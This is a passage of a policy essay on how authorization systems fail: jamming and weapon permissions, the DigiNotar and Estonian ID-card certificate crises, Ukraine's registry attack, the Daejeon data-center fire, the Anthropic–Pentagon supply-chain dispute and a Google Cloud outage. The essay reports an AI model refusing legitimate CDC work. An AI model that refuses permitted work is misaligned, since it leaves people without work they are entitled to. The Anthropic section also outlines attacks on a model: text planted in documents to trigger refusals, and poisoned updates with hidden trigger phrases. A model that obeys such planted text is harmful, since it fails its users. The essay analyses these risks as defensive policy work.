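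Finally, Oktenli asks testers to record what a weapon has permission to do at each moment while they jam it in pulses. A Pentagon manual already calls for tests of autonomous systems under electronic attack, but according to Oktenli, no standard test tracks permissions over time. His essay contains no trial results, so how well slow recovery works in practice is still unknown.

### A jammer that runs for two seconds in every ten

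Suppose an enemy jams the munition for two seconds, stops for eight, and repeats this for as long as the munition is overhead. If permission returns as soon as the jamming stops, the munition has permission to attack 80 percent of the time. If the munition must first go 30 seconds without jamming, it never gets permission, because no gap lasts longer than eight seconds.

More generally, let *J* be the length of each pulse, *G* the length of the gap between pulses, and *R* the number of clean seconds the munition needs. The share of time in which it has permission is

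(*G* − *R*) / (*G* + *J*)

if *R* is shorter than *G*, and zero otherwise. To keep the munition from ever regaining permission, the enemy only has to make the gaps no longer than *R*. The jammer then transmits for *J* / (*J* + *R*) of the time. With two-second pulses, this gives:

| Clean seconds needed (*R*) | Time with permission when the enemy jams 2 seconds in 10 | Time the enemy must transmit to deny permission completely |
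|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 50% |
| 5 | 30% | 29% |
| 8 | 0% | 20% |
| 30 | 0% | 6% |

The first row makes instant recovery look slightly better than it is. A munition that needs five uninterrupted seconds to finish its dive has to start in the first three seconds of each gap, so it can begin a successful attack only 30 percent of the time.

The last column shows how slow recovery helps an enemy. A munition that recovers instantly has to be jammed continuously, but one that waits for 30 seconds without interference needs to be jammed for only two seconds in every 32. In principle, one jammer could then alternate among 16 munitions on different frequencies. Intermittent jamming would also use less power and, as Oktenli notes, can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming. He gives this as a reason for slow recovery, since an enemy could use short pulses to manipulate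 a munition that recovers at once. But the same pulses would completely disarm one that recovers slowly.

This strengthens the objection that the enemy will create a sanctuary by jamming all the time, because the jamming no longer has to be constant. Besides the reduced duties described earlier, Oktenli suggests that a jammed weapon could still attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree about them. That would shrink the sanctuary, since the enemy would have to fool the sensors as well as jam the link.

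It also gives the munition more authority to act alone. If the operator had already chosen the target, even the 2012 rule would have allowed the attack. If not, the munition would select its own target while out of contact, and denying the enemy a sanctuary would mean accepting the risk the rule was meant to prevent. A commander could limit that risk by approving only a narrow class of targets in advance. Jammers are an obvious candidate because they reveal their position whenever they transmit, but an enemy could still put a cheap transmitter on the roof of a hospital.

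A better recovery rule could also make denial harder by counting clean seconds without requiring them to be consecutive. Suppose the munition has permission whenever the link is up and at least 24 of the last 30 seconds were clean. The jammer that runs for two seconds in ten leaves exactly 24, so the munition keeps its permission 80 percent of the time. To deny permission completely, the enemy has to transmit more than 20 percent of the time instead of 6 percent. This rule is also harder to manipulate than instant recovery, because an enemy who wants the munition to have permission at a chosen moment must first leave it almost undisturbed for half a minute.

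The operator could also restore the munition's permission with a new approval, which can arrive in a single gap. Eight seconds are enough for the operator to see the target, take the five seconds that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants, and send a short signed message, with perhaps two or three seconds to spare. If the approval covered only that target and stayed valid through the next pulse, the munition could complete its attack. To prevent this, an enemy would have to shorten the gaps by transmitting more, which makes the jammer easier to find and destroy.

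## Government certificates and registries

A jammed munition can accept a short signed approval because someone loaded its operator's public key before takeoff. A government can't load keys in advance for every citizen, company and court it deals with, so it relies on certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular person, office or website. An organization called a certificate authority checks identities and signs these statements.

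Suppose a woman opens her city's website to pay a parking fine. Her browser receives the site's certificate and checks whether the authority that signed it is on a trust list, which the browser's maker maintains. If the authority isn't listed, she gets a warning instead of the page. Computers that exchange tax returns or court papers make a similar check without a person involved, and if it fails, they may not connect.

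Certificates also support digital signatures. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, EU law treats a digital signature as equivalent to a handwritten one if it is "qualified", which requires a strictly regulated kind of certificate. A state that signs its acts this way needs a certificate authority that others trust, or nobody can verify the signatures.

An authority can revoke a single certificate, for example because a thief has the key. A browser maker can remove the whole authority from its trust list. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a Dutch government audit, explained that for users of that browser, this has much the same effect as revoking every certificate the authority has issued. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that browsers often didn't check whether a certificate was still valid, or didn't clearly warn the user when the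 check failed. Such browsers fail open, so revoking a certificate doesn't reliably stop a thief from using it.

### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that issued certificates under its own brand and a stricter government scheme. The cabinet reported in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that a hacker may have started probing the company on 6 June 2011. DigiNotar detected a break-in on 19 June but concealed it. In July the intruder began making false certificates, which could be used to impersonate websites such as Google's. In late August a user in Iran reported that his browser had warned him about the certificate when he logged in to Gmail. The number of known false certificates eventually passed 500, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*.

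For several days, officials told government bodies that their DigiNotar certificates were safe as far as anyone knew. On Friday 2 September, the security company Fox-IT reported that it could no longer rule out that these had been compromised too. Early on Saturday morning, the interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, announced that the government had withdrawn its trust in DigiNotar and taken over its certificate operations.

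According to CIO, Donner said that withdrawing all the certificates at once would disturb or even block automatic communication between computers, so the government chose a "phased and controlled" migration to other suppliers. It could withdraw the certificates in stages because it was now running DigiNotar's systems.

Officials didn't know what suddenly withdrawing the certificates would break. Dirkx found that the government had no list of which certificates its offices used, or for what. Over the weekend, chief information officers across the government identified where they expected trouble: payments and taxes, court papers and bailiffs, the population register and the DigiD login that citizens use, employment and benefit offices, and the police.

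Microsoft nearly made the decision for Dutch officials, because it planned to release a Windows update on Tuesday 6 September that would block every DigiNotar certificate, including the government's. *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, a review by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie), describes how the crisis committee discussed its options on the Sunday before. If officials called the certificates safe and Microsoft then blocked them, the public would lose trust. If officials called them unsafe, they might cause the damage themselves. If everyone carried on as usual, it was unclear who would take responsibility if the certificates turned out to be unsafe.

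Microsoft hesitated too, because it feared losing its customers' trust if other companies blocked DigiNotar and it didn't. On Monday morning it agreed to wait. In *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*, Forstrom (2011) confirmed that the company would delay the update in the Netherlands for a week at the Dutch government's explicit request. Dutch users could install it manually from 6 September, and automatic installation followed on the 13th. Microsoft backed out of a joint press release because it didn't want to look as if a state was guiding its security decisions.

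The replacement of certificates went unevenly. Other certificate authorities issued replacements in the order customers applied, although ministers were ready to set priorities if necessary. Lawyers had about 13,000 certificates to replace. The day before the automatic update, about 29 percent of the smaller municipalities weren't ready, even though the government had decided to send seven teams of specialists to help. The Tax Administration blocked the update on its own machines to give itself more time.

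The telecoms regulator, OPTA, then disrupted the ministry's plan. Its *Besluit beëindiging registratie certificatiedienstverlener* (2011) ended DigiNotar's registration at noon on 14 September, after which the company had to revoke all its qualified certificates. Affected organizations, including other government bodies, sued the regulator. The land registry, notaries and bailiffs needed special arrangements to keep exchanging data after 28 September, according to a minister's letter to the Tweede Kamer (2011).

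According to the cabinet, as reported in Computable, there were no serious failures. The update disrupted online services at a few municipalities, and the introduction of an onboard computer for taxis was delayed by about six months. Dirkx also found no great damage to continuity, but attributed this partly to luck, because the worst news came on a Friday and officials had the weekend to prepare. Van der Meulen (2013), in *DigiNotar*, nevertheless called the affair the first Dutch digital disaster and blamed it partly on the lack of an effective plan for limiting the damage. Her criticism is reasonable, because officials had to find out during the crisis who depended on the certificates.

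### Keeping a suspect key for a while

The Dutch government deliberately kept relying on certificates it no longer trusted. SCL's legal commentary *The DigiNotar Case* points out that this allowed possibly compromised transactions between citizens and the government to continue.

The added risk was probably modest. Fox-IT reported that a change to DigiNotar's status service on 1 September had effectively revoked the remaining false certificates, although this helped only where software checked the service. Forstrom wrote that Windows Vista and later versions had protected their users since 29 August. The extra week mainly exposed Dutch people with older versions of Windows, and anyone who encountered a false certificate that investigators hadn't found yet.

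A short delay can prevent most of the disruption. Suppose that 1,000 offices replace their certificates at an even pace over 14 days. If the government revokes all the old certificates on the first day, the average office is offline for a week, which makes 7,000 office-days. If the government waits a week, 500 offices have already switched, and the rest are offline for three and a half days on average, or 1,750 office-days. In general, waiting for a share *s* of the replacement period reduces the disruption to

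(1 − *s*)²

of what immediate revocation would cause. The first week of waiting saves 5,250 office-days and the second only 1,750, while a forger gains about as much from each day of the second week as from each day of the first. This favors a short delay with a fixed end. It also assumes that the offices actually use the time to replace their certificates, which not all Dutch municipalities managed to do.

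The government also couldn't set the timetable alone. Microsoft could have made the certificates useless on most Dutch computers, and the regulator, OPTA, did end the qualified ones early. An enemy might therefore have been able to disrupt Dutch services just by convincing Microsoft or OPTA that DigiNotar was unsafe, without using a false certificate against those services.

### Estonia's identity cards, 2017

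An Estonian identity card has a chip with private keys that the owner uses to log in to services and sign documents. On 30 August 2017, researchers told RIA, the country's Information System Authority, about a flaw in cards issued since October 2014. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) explains that an attacker could eventually have calculated a card's private key from its public key and then impersonated the owner. Early reports put the number of affected cards at almost 750,000, but RIA later put it at about 800,000, in a country of 1.3 million people.

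Estonia kept the cards working for just over nine weeks. Early on, it closed the public database of keys, according to The Register's *Kurat võtku! Estonia identifies security risk in almost 750,000 ID cards* (2017). This made an attack harder, because an attacker needs a card's public key to calculate the private one. Meanwhile, RIA and Estonian companies developed an update that moved the cards to a different kind of cryptography. On 2 November the prime minister announced that the government would suspend the certificates. He knew of no identity theft so far, but officials now considered the threat real. The suspension took effect the next day and covered 760,000 cards.

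During the Dutch delay, many offices replaced their certificates before the old ones stopped working, because other suppliers could issue new ones straight away. In Estonia, nearly all the affected cards still had their old certificates when the government suspended them. The nine-week delay there was useful mainly because the update was ready by the end of it. Without the update, the cards might have been unusable for the whole autumn.

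After the suspension, people had to renew their cards before using them for online voting, banking or electronic prescriptions, according to SC Magazine. They could do so from their own computers or at a police service point. A month later, about 330,000 cards, well under half, had the update, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). The government planned to terminate, from April 2018, the certificates of any cards that still lacked it, according to *Important information for ID-card users*, a notice from the Estonian bank LHV.

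People who couldn't renew at once could use Mobile-ID, which works through a phone and didn't have the flaw. Cards issued before October 2014 didn't have it either. A suspended card was still valid when its owner showed it to a clerk. After the update, renewed cards couldn't sign files in an older format, as id.ee's *Updates for ID-card Security Risk in November 2017* warned.

An enemy might have been able to end the nine weeks early by cracking a single card. The police board said the law would oblige it to revoke all the affected cards if anyone cracked one, Vaba Eesti Sõna reported. The rule protects people from forgery, but an attacker who cracked a card and published the proof in September could have disabled hundreds of thousands of cards before the update was ready. Schneier on Security's *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw* (2017) quotes recommendations that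 would reduce this danger, including relying less on a single identity platform and building more capacity to update and replace cards remotely and in person.

### Ukraine's registries, December 2024

On 19 December 2024, hackers attacked the state registers run by Ukraine's Ministry of Justice. The ministry manages around 60 databases, according to The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack*. They hold records including property ownership, marriages and company registrations. They also serve as authorization records. For instance, a notary handling the sale of an apartment needs to know that the seller owns it and that no court has frozen it.

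Within a day or so of the attack, the Security Service of Ukraine named a hacker group belonging to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, as its main line of inquiry, but said it couldn't disclose all the details. It also opened a war crimes case. Russia had an obvious motive, but the public evidence doesn't establish who carried out the attack. Ukrainian officials said the attackers had been preparing for months, according to The Kyiv Independent.

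The ministry caused part of the outage itself. Babel's *Large-scale cyberattack by the Russian Federation* reported that the ministry suspended all its registers for security reasons, so it's hard to tell how many the attackers disabled and how many the ministry switched off to protect them. The ministry said that all the data survived.

Without the real estate register, nobody could buy, sell or lease property long term, according to *Ukraine*, a notice from the law firm Baker McKenzie. Interior ministry service centers suspended some services. 112.ua reported that the tax service, the pension fund and the border guard were among the bodies whose electronic exchange of register data had to be restored afterwards.

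Notaries kept doing some of their work without the registers. The first three registers to return covered powers of attorney, inheritance and the special forms on which notaries write documents. When they came back, the ministry said that within five business days notaries would enter everything they had done during the outage, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine's Justice Ministry restores first three registers after Russian cyberattack*. Online registration of births and marriages returned on 4 January and the company register on 9 January. On 20 January, 32 days after the attack, the ministry announced that the remaining critical registers were working.

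Even then, notaries had only limited access to the property register, according to NV's *Ukrainian state registers resume operations after cyberattack by Russia*, because officials were still adding claims on property from the weeks of the outage. Without this limit, if a bailiff had frozen a debtor's house in early January and officials hadn't yet recorded the freeze, the debtor could have sold the house to someone who checked the register and found nothing wrong.

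A ministry official told The Kyiv Independent that the attack had not achieved its goals. This is true if the goal was to destroy the records or stop the government from working. But even without destroying the data, the attackers held up most property deals in the country for a month, which is a substantial result.

### The Daejeon fire, September 2025

On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries. The center belongs to the National Information Resources Service, which runs computer systems for ministries and local governments. The fire burned for nearly 22 hours. It destroyed 96 systems, and operators shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat, BEST Magazine reported. Officials later raised the number of affected systems from 647 to 709, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Number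 of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*.

Just before the Chuseok holiday, the fire disrupted mobile identity cards, postal deliveries, the main public service portal and the site for reserving cremations. Businesses lost access to the government's procurement system. The fire, in Daejeon, also disabled the authorization check on the door of the government complex in Seoul, about 140 kilometers away. A photograph in The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* shows a notice there saying that people couldn't enter with their mobile passes.

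Recovery was slow because standby servers covered only 4.3 percent of the center. In other cases only the data was backed up, and staff had to find machines to run it on. Three days after the fire, 73 of the 647 services then on the list were working again, including 20 of the 36 most essential ones, according to Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*. By 9 October, 27 percent of the revised total were working. The Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident* reported that the share passed half on 17 October, when 77.5 percent of the top-grade systems were back. The last system returned by 30 December, 95 days after the fire.

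Some of the data was lost permanently because G-Drive, a shared service where officials kept 858 terabytes of working files, had no backup. The service had 125,000 actual users. The Ministry of Personnel Management was hit especially hard because it reportedly stored all its work there instead of on office computers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery*. An interior ministry official believed that final reports had survived in a separate document-approval system. The drafts and notes behind them were probably lost.

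The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* reported that government email also failed, and that civil servants used private messaging apps until it returned. The apps kept people in touch but moved official business onto services outside the government's control, where an enemy might find it easier to intercept. The Ukrainians intercepted a Russian officer's report of a general's death when he made it on an ordinary phone.

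The country's disease control agency improvised more successfully. When it lost the system that collects reports of infectious diseases, it told doctors to report the most dangerous ones through a telephone hotline. Within a day it had also set up commercial web forms for local health centers to report less urgent diseases. When the original system came back a month later, the agency compared the two sets of records. For the diseases it compared, the forms had captured 3,913 cases, about 95 percent of the 4,098 in the official record. Some of the gap probably came from cases that laboratories confirmed later.

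### How close they came to paralysis

None of these failures stopped a government from making decisions or getting its officials to carry them out. Ukraine kept fighting a war while its registers were down, and South Korean ministries ran a recovery effort while hundreds of government systems were offline. But the government services that people needed to book a cremation or buy an apartment were unavailable.

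The hardest tasks to do by hand were those that required proof that a right still existed. A paper deed can show that someone bought an apartment in 2019, but not that she still owns it or that no court has frozen it since. For that, every notary in the country has to consult the same up-to-date record. Wills are easier, because a notary can witness one on paper and register it later, usually without harm. Powers of attorney fall in between. A notary can write a new one on paper, but without the register nobody can check whether another notary cancelled an existing one the day before. A verifying server has the same problem when it can't reach its list of revoked keys.

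Automatic exchanges between computers were also hard to replace. A citizen whose card stops working can explain the problem to a clerk, but there is no such fallback when a tax computer rejects a court's certificate, because staff can't retype thousands of messages a day. This was the Dutch government's main reason for keeping DigiNotar's certificates in use. An AI agent that has to consult a cloud provider's permission service would similarly lack a manual fallback if that service were unavailable.

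The disease agency succeeded because its reports were short and any late or duplicate ones could be corrected afterwards. A government could prepare for other work of this kind by deciding in advance what clerks may record on paper and how they will reconcile it later. It can do less for property sales, where two honest notaries could certify sales of the same apartment to different buyers before comparing their records.

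War would make most of these fallbacks less reliable. Of the four cases, only Ukraine's was a wartime attack, and there the attackers left the data intact. The South Koreans had working phones and commercial web services that nobody was trying to disable. The Dutch had Microsoft's cooperation and a free weekend to work in. An enemy could hit a data center with a missile and attack the phone network the same morning. A government with only 4.3 percent of its systems ready to switch over would then have to rebuild the rest during the attacks.

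## The AI supplier as gatekeeper: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The South Korean government owned the data center that burned in Daejeon, but a military that uses a commercial AI model also depends on the company that made it, which may have its own views on how soldiers should use the model. A company that can refuse a task, suspend the service or alter the model may have become part of the military's authorization infrastructure, much as SpaceX has for troops who need Starlink. An enemy could try to stop the military by interfering with the company.

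The most detailed public evidence comes from a 2026 dispute between the American AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. They fought in two courts over who decides what the military may do with Anthropic's model, Claude. No enemy was involved, but during the lawsuits Anthropic's executives had to explain what they can do to a model on a classified network, and the government had the chance to contradict them.

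### Two limits and two rulings

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for purposes including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon knew of these limits in July 2025, when it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

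That fall the department demanded new terms allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would either designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

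Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March under two statutes that define a supply chain risk differently, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the department may choose its contractors but objected to the department's use of a law that the company described as a defense against sabotage by hostile actors.

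On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. The statute in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and she found no reason to think Anthropic would do so. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the government in case No. 26-1049. According to the National Law Review, the second statute covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that this requires no bad motive. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

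The department may therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it on department work, although Lin's injunction against the other designation still stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

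### Who could stop the model

In March, Reuters quoted Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, as saying that a model could "just stop in the middle of an operation." In the memo that justified the designation, he wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during combat if the company thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. On 17 March he told the California court that this was "reasonably likely."

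Anthropic's executives replied that they had no means of doing it. Once the company hands a finished model to the department or a prime contractor, it can't access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users type. The model also doesn't change by itself. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new one, and the department and the cloud companies that host the model test the new version before the department approves it. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit the same thing, according to *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026).

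These statements come from a company with a great deal at stake, and outsiders can't inspect a classified network. But the department has access to it and offered no evidence against the statements. By 24 March, Michael's next declaration had dropped the claim of a shutdown and discussed only the danger of updates. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

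The D.C. Circuit majority therefore relied on what Anthropic does before a model reaches the military. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. They also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests. Katsas concluded that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary and within the contract.

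Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce," and would have limited it to deliberate, deceptive subversion. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, quotes her warning that under the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce limits the department dislikes is certainly a risk.

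When a commander needs a model in the middle of a battle, a supplier's refusal on principle does as much damage as a malicious one. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government, argues that a vendor's power to withhold or alter technology is a risk even if the vendor doesn't intend sabotage.

But the same is true of most software suppliers. The National Law Review's example is a company that can cut off an online service when a customer doesn't pay. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the department replaces Claude with a rival's model on similar terms, it will still depend on a supplier that trains the model and decides what goes into the next version.

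On this evidence, Anthropic isn't part of the authorization check when someone uses Claude Gov, because the model can answer without contacting the company. Anthropic has influence when it trains the model and when the department needs a new one.

### Trained refusals

The D.C. Circuit majority noted that Anthropic admits to encoding restrictions into Claude. This is consistent with Lin's finding that the company had no technical means of enforcing its two limits on military use, because a model trained to refuse some requests can still carry out others that a contract forbids.

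The best-documented refusals happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, where the ordinary commercial model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its contractors to fix the problem. Nothing in the record suggests malice, but the incident shows that a model can refuse legitimate government work because its developers didn't anticipate that user when training it.

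An enemy might be able to cause such refusals on purpose. Suppose an intelligence unit uses a model to summarize captured documents. The enemy could fill its own files with passages that look like requests for something the model won't do, hoping the model refuses the whole batch. The attackers in the 2025 intrusion did the reverse when they got a model to comply by presenting its work as authorized. Isolating the network wouldn't prevent this, because the tendency to refuse is built into the model and the enemy's text arrives in the documents.

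The department tests each model before approving it, using prompts that resemble real work. Such tests are good at finding refusals like the CDC's but worse at finding those an enemy has deliberately searched for. There is no public evidence that anyone has tried this attack on Claude Gov. Analysts could respond by reading the documents themselves or using another model, so the attack would do the most harm where nobody had time to do either.

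### Contract terms

Anthropic's two limits were promises the department made as a customer. A contract can't stop a program from running, and Anthropic couldn't see whether the department was keeping those promises.

Michael told the California court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. If so, an enemy who cut the phone line could have prevented an officer from getting that permission.

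Even then, the enemy would have gained little, because the call would have applied only to the two prohibited uses and Claude would have kept working whether or not anyone called. An officer in an emergency could have gone ahead without calling and left any legal dispute for later. The evidence for the arrangement is also weak, since Michael gave this account in a declaration for the lawsuit. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

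An enemy could more plausibly try to turn supplier and customer against each other. The department complained, among other things, that an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use, but Michael still cited the question as evidence of hostility. A forged report of an atrocity involving Claude might do more damage, since the two parties already distrusted each other. This approach would be slow and unreliable, and nobody has shown that a foreign government tried it.

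### Withheld updates

If Anthropic stopped supplying new models, the one already on the network would keep running, but the loss would grow over months as other models improved and enemies learned the old one's weaknesses. At the hearing in May, Katsas stressed that AI changes quickly, so he thought it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the one the department would need three months later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

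An enemy could exploit the need for updates by breaking into the supplier and tampering with a model before delivery. Lin gave little weight to the government's worry about poisoned versions because the government had no evidence that Anthropic would deliver one or that the department's tests would miss it. But an intruder could tamper with a model even if the supplier never would. Testers can't try every prompt, so a hidden fault that appears only after a particular phrase might get through, whichever company trained the model.

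The intruder might not need to tamper with anything. If the break-in became known, the department would probably delay approval of the new model while it investigated, leaving its users with the old one. Something similar reportedly happened on the US Air Force's Cloud One platform, where a breach led to a block on software updates.

### Remote shut-off

Michael warned about a remote shut-off, which could stop a model everywhere at once. The court record is strong evidence that Anthropic can't shut off Claude Gov remotely. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

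The commercial version, by contrast, has safeguards that detect what Anthropic considers harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Anthropic can therefore refuse requests in real time from a civilian agency that relies on this version. An enemy who stole an employee's login might misuse the account to try to get it suspended. How often this would work is unknown, and it didn't happen at the CDC.

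Lin's findings concern Anthropic, and they don't rule out a shutdown by someone else in the supply chain. Claude Gov runs on partners' platforms, and whoever operates those platforms can presumably turn them off. An enemy could try to seize the operator's controls, as the attackers did with Viasat's modems, or bomb the building that houses the computers.

### When the customer cuts itself off

During the dispute, only the government itself deliberately cut off government users. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration said it would suspend Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told teams using Anthropic's AI to pause work it was funding. The following Monday, the health department told employees to "understand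 dependencies and identify potential alternatives." During the DigiNotar crisis, the Dutch government also had to find out what depended on the company.

An enemy might cause the same result by convincing senior officials that a supplier was compromised. The forged evidence wouldn't have to be careful if officials acted as quickly as they did here. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, and the only analysis behind it was a four-page memo that Michael completed the following Monday. For the designation in the California case, the department's rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. An independent assessment would help defend against this kind of deception, because intelligence officers are more likely than contract negotiators to recognize an enemy's forgery.

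The military itself moved more slowly, which probably spared it a serious disruption. War with Iran began within days of the break, and the department gave its units 180 days to remove Claude. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the military was relying more on OpenAI's models, but that it was still unclear whether it had found an adequate replacement. A sudden cut-off in March could have disrupted wartime work, but how badly is unknown because no one has published a list of what depended on Claude.

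### Frozen copies, old versions and more suppliers

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch* proposes that the government should have the legal and technical authority to stop a mission-critical AI system, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one, and continue operating if the relationship with the vendor fails.

**A frozen version** is a copy of the model that the government can keep running without the supplier. Anthropic's account suggests that the military already has part of what this requires, since a deployed model doesn't change. The military would also need a lasting right to use the copy, and its own computers and staff to run it. It could then keep using the model if the supplier withdrew or went bankrupt, or if an enemy put the supplier out of action.

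The copy would keep its flaws, and an enemy would have time to find them. It would also keep its trained refusals, so it wouldn't solve the problem that most concerned the D.C. Circuit. The government itself would have to retrain the model to fix either problem. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that the department wants rights to modify and upgrade military AI with or without the contractor's participation.

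Those rights would also let the department train away the model's restraints on misuse. Anthropic's limits were already weak, because the company couldn't see or stop a violation, but the department still had to ask for new terms. That gave Anthropic a chance to refuse, and the public learned of the disagreement. A department with its own modifiable copy could start using it for mass surveillance without asking anyone outside the government. Congress could put the same limits into law, which would bind the department no matter who supplied the model.

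**A right to roll back** lets the government return to an earlier version when a new one misbehaves. This is the cheapest remedy and the best answer to a poisoned update, provided someone detects the poisoning. However, rolling back also restores any flaws fixed since the earlier version. An enemy who knows of one could spread doubts about the new version to push the military back to the old one. The department could reduce this risk by ruling out versions with serious known flaws, though it would then have fewer to fall back on.

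**Using several suppliers** would make it harder for one company's decision, or an attack on one company, to stop the work. But the department would have to test every model and train people to use it, because a backup that nobody has tested or practiced with won't be much use when the main model fails. If testing a new model takes two weeks and each supplier releases one every three months, one supplier would require eight weeks of testing a year, and four would require 32.

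More suppliers also means each has less power to restrain misuse, because the department can give a task that one company prohibits to another that allows it. Hegseth made this point in February when he told Anthropic's executives that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The military is then effectively limited by what the most permissive supplier will accept.

Having a choice of models also does not remove dependence on the other companies involved. Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns and licenses to the government the Maven Smart System, a platform that the US military uses in many of its targeting operations. The platform includes language models from several companies, but users who can switch models could still be unable to work if the platform itself failed. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and maintain key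 parts of its AI systems, starting with the data. They accept that this would be less efficient at first and cost more up front.

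## Permission checks for AI agents

Claude Gov can answer without contacting its maker, but an AI agent that uses a cloud provider's services needs the provider to approve each request. On 12 June 2025, Google's program for approving these requests crashed in every region of the world at about the same time, which Google blamed on one of its own updates.

### The Google Cloud outage

Service Control is a program that checks that a request from outside is authorized and within its limits, including the customer's quota, which caps how much of a service the customer may use. Each region runs its own copy of Service Control with its own database of rules, so a fault in one region shouldn't stop the others. But quotas apply worldwide, so a change to the rules in one database reaches all the others within seconds.

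*Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, whose online checkout depended on Google, reproduces Google's full incident report. On 29 May, engineers added a new quota check to Service Control. They installed it one region at a time to catch faults before they spread, but the faulty code ran only when it met a particular kind of rule, and none appeared during the rollout. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, an update added a rule with blank fields, and the rule spread to every region. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so each copy of Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same rule and crashed again.

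Google's engineers started working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten. They had the new check's off switch ready after about 25 minutes and had applied it everywhere after about 40. The smaller regions began to recover first.

Recovery took much longer in us-central1, a large region in the central United States. As the copies of Service Control there restarted, they all queried the same database and overloaded it. Service Control lacked the usual protection, which is to make each copy wait a random time before it tries, and longer after each failure. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some traffic to other databases. The region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover fully. Google (2025) put the whole incident at three hours in a preliminary notice, and some products needed up to an hour more to clear their backlogs.

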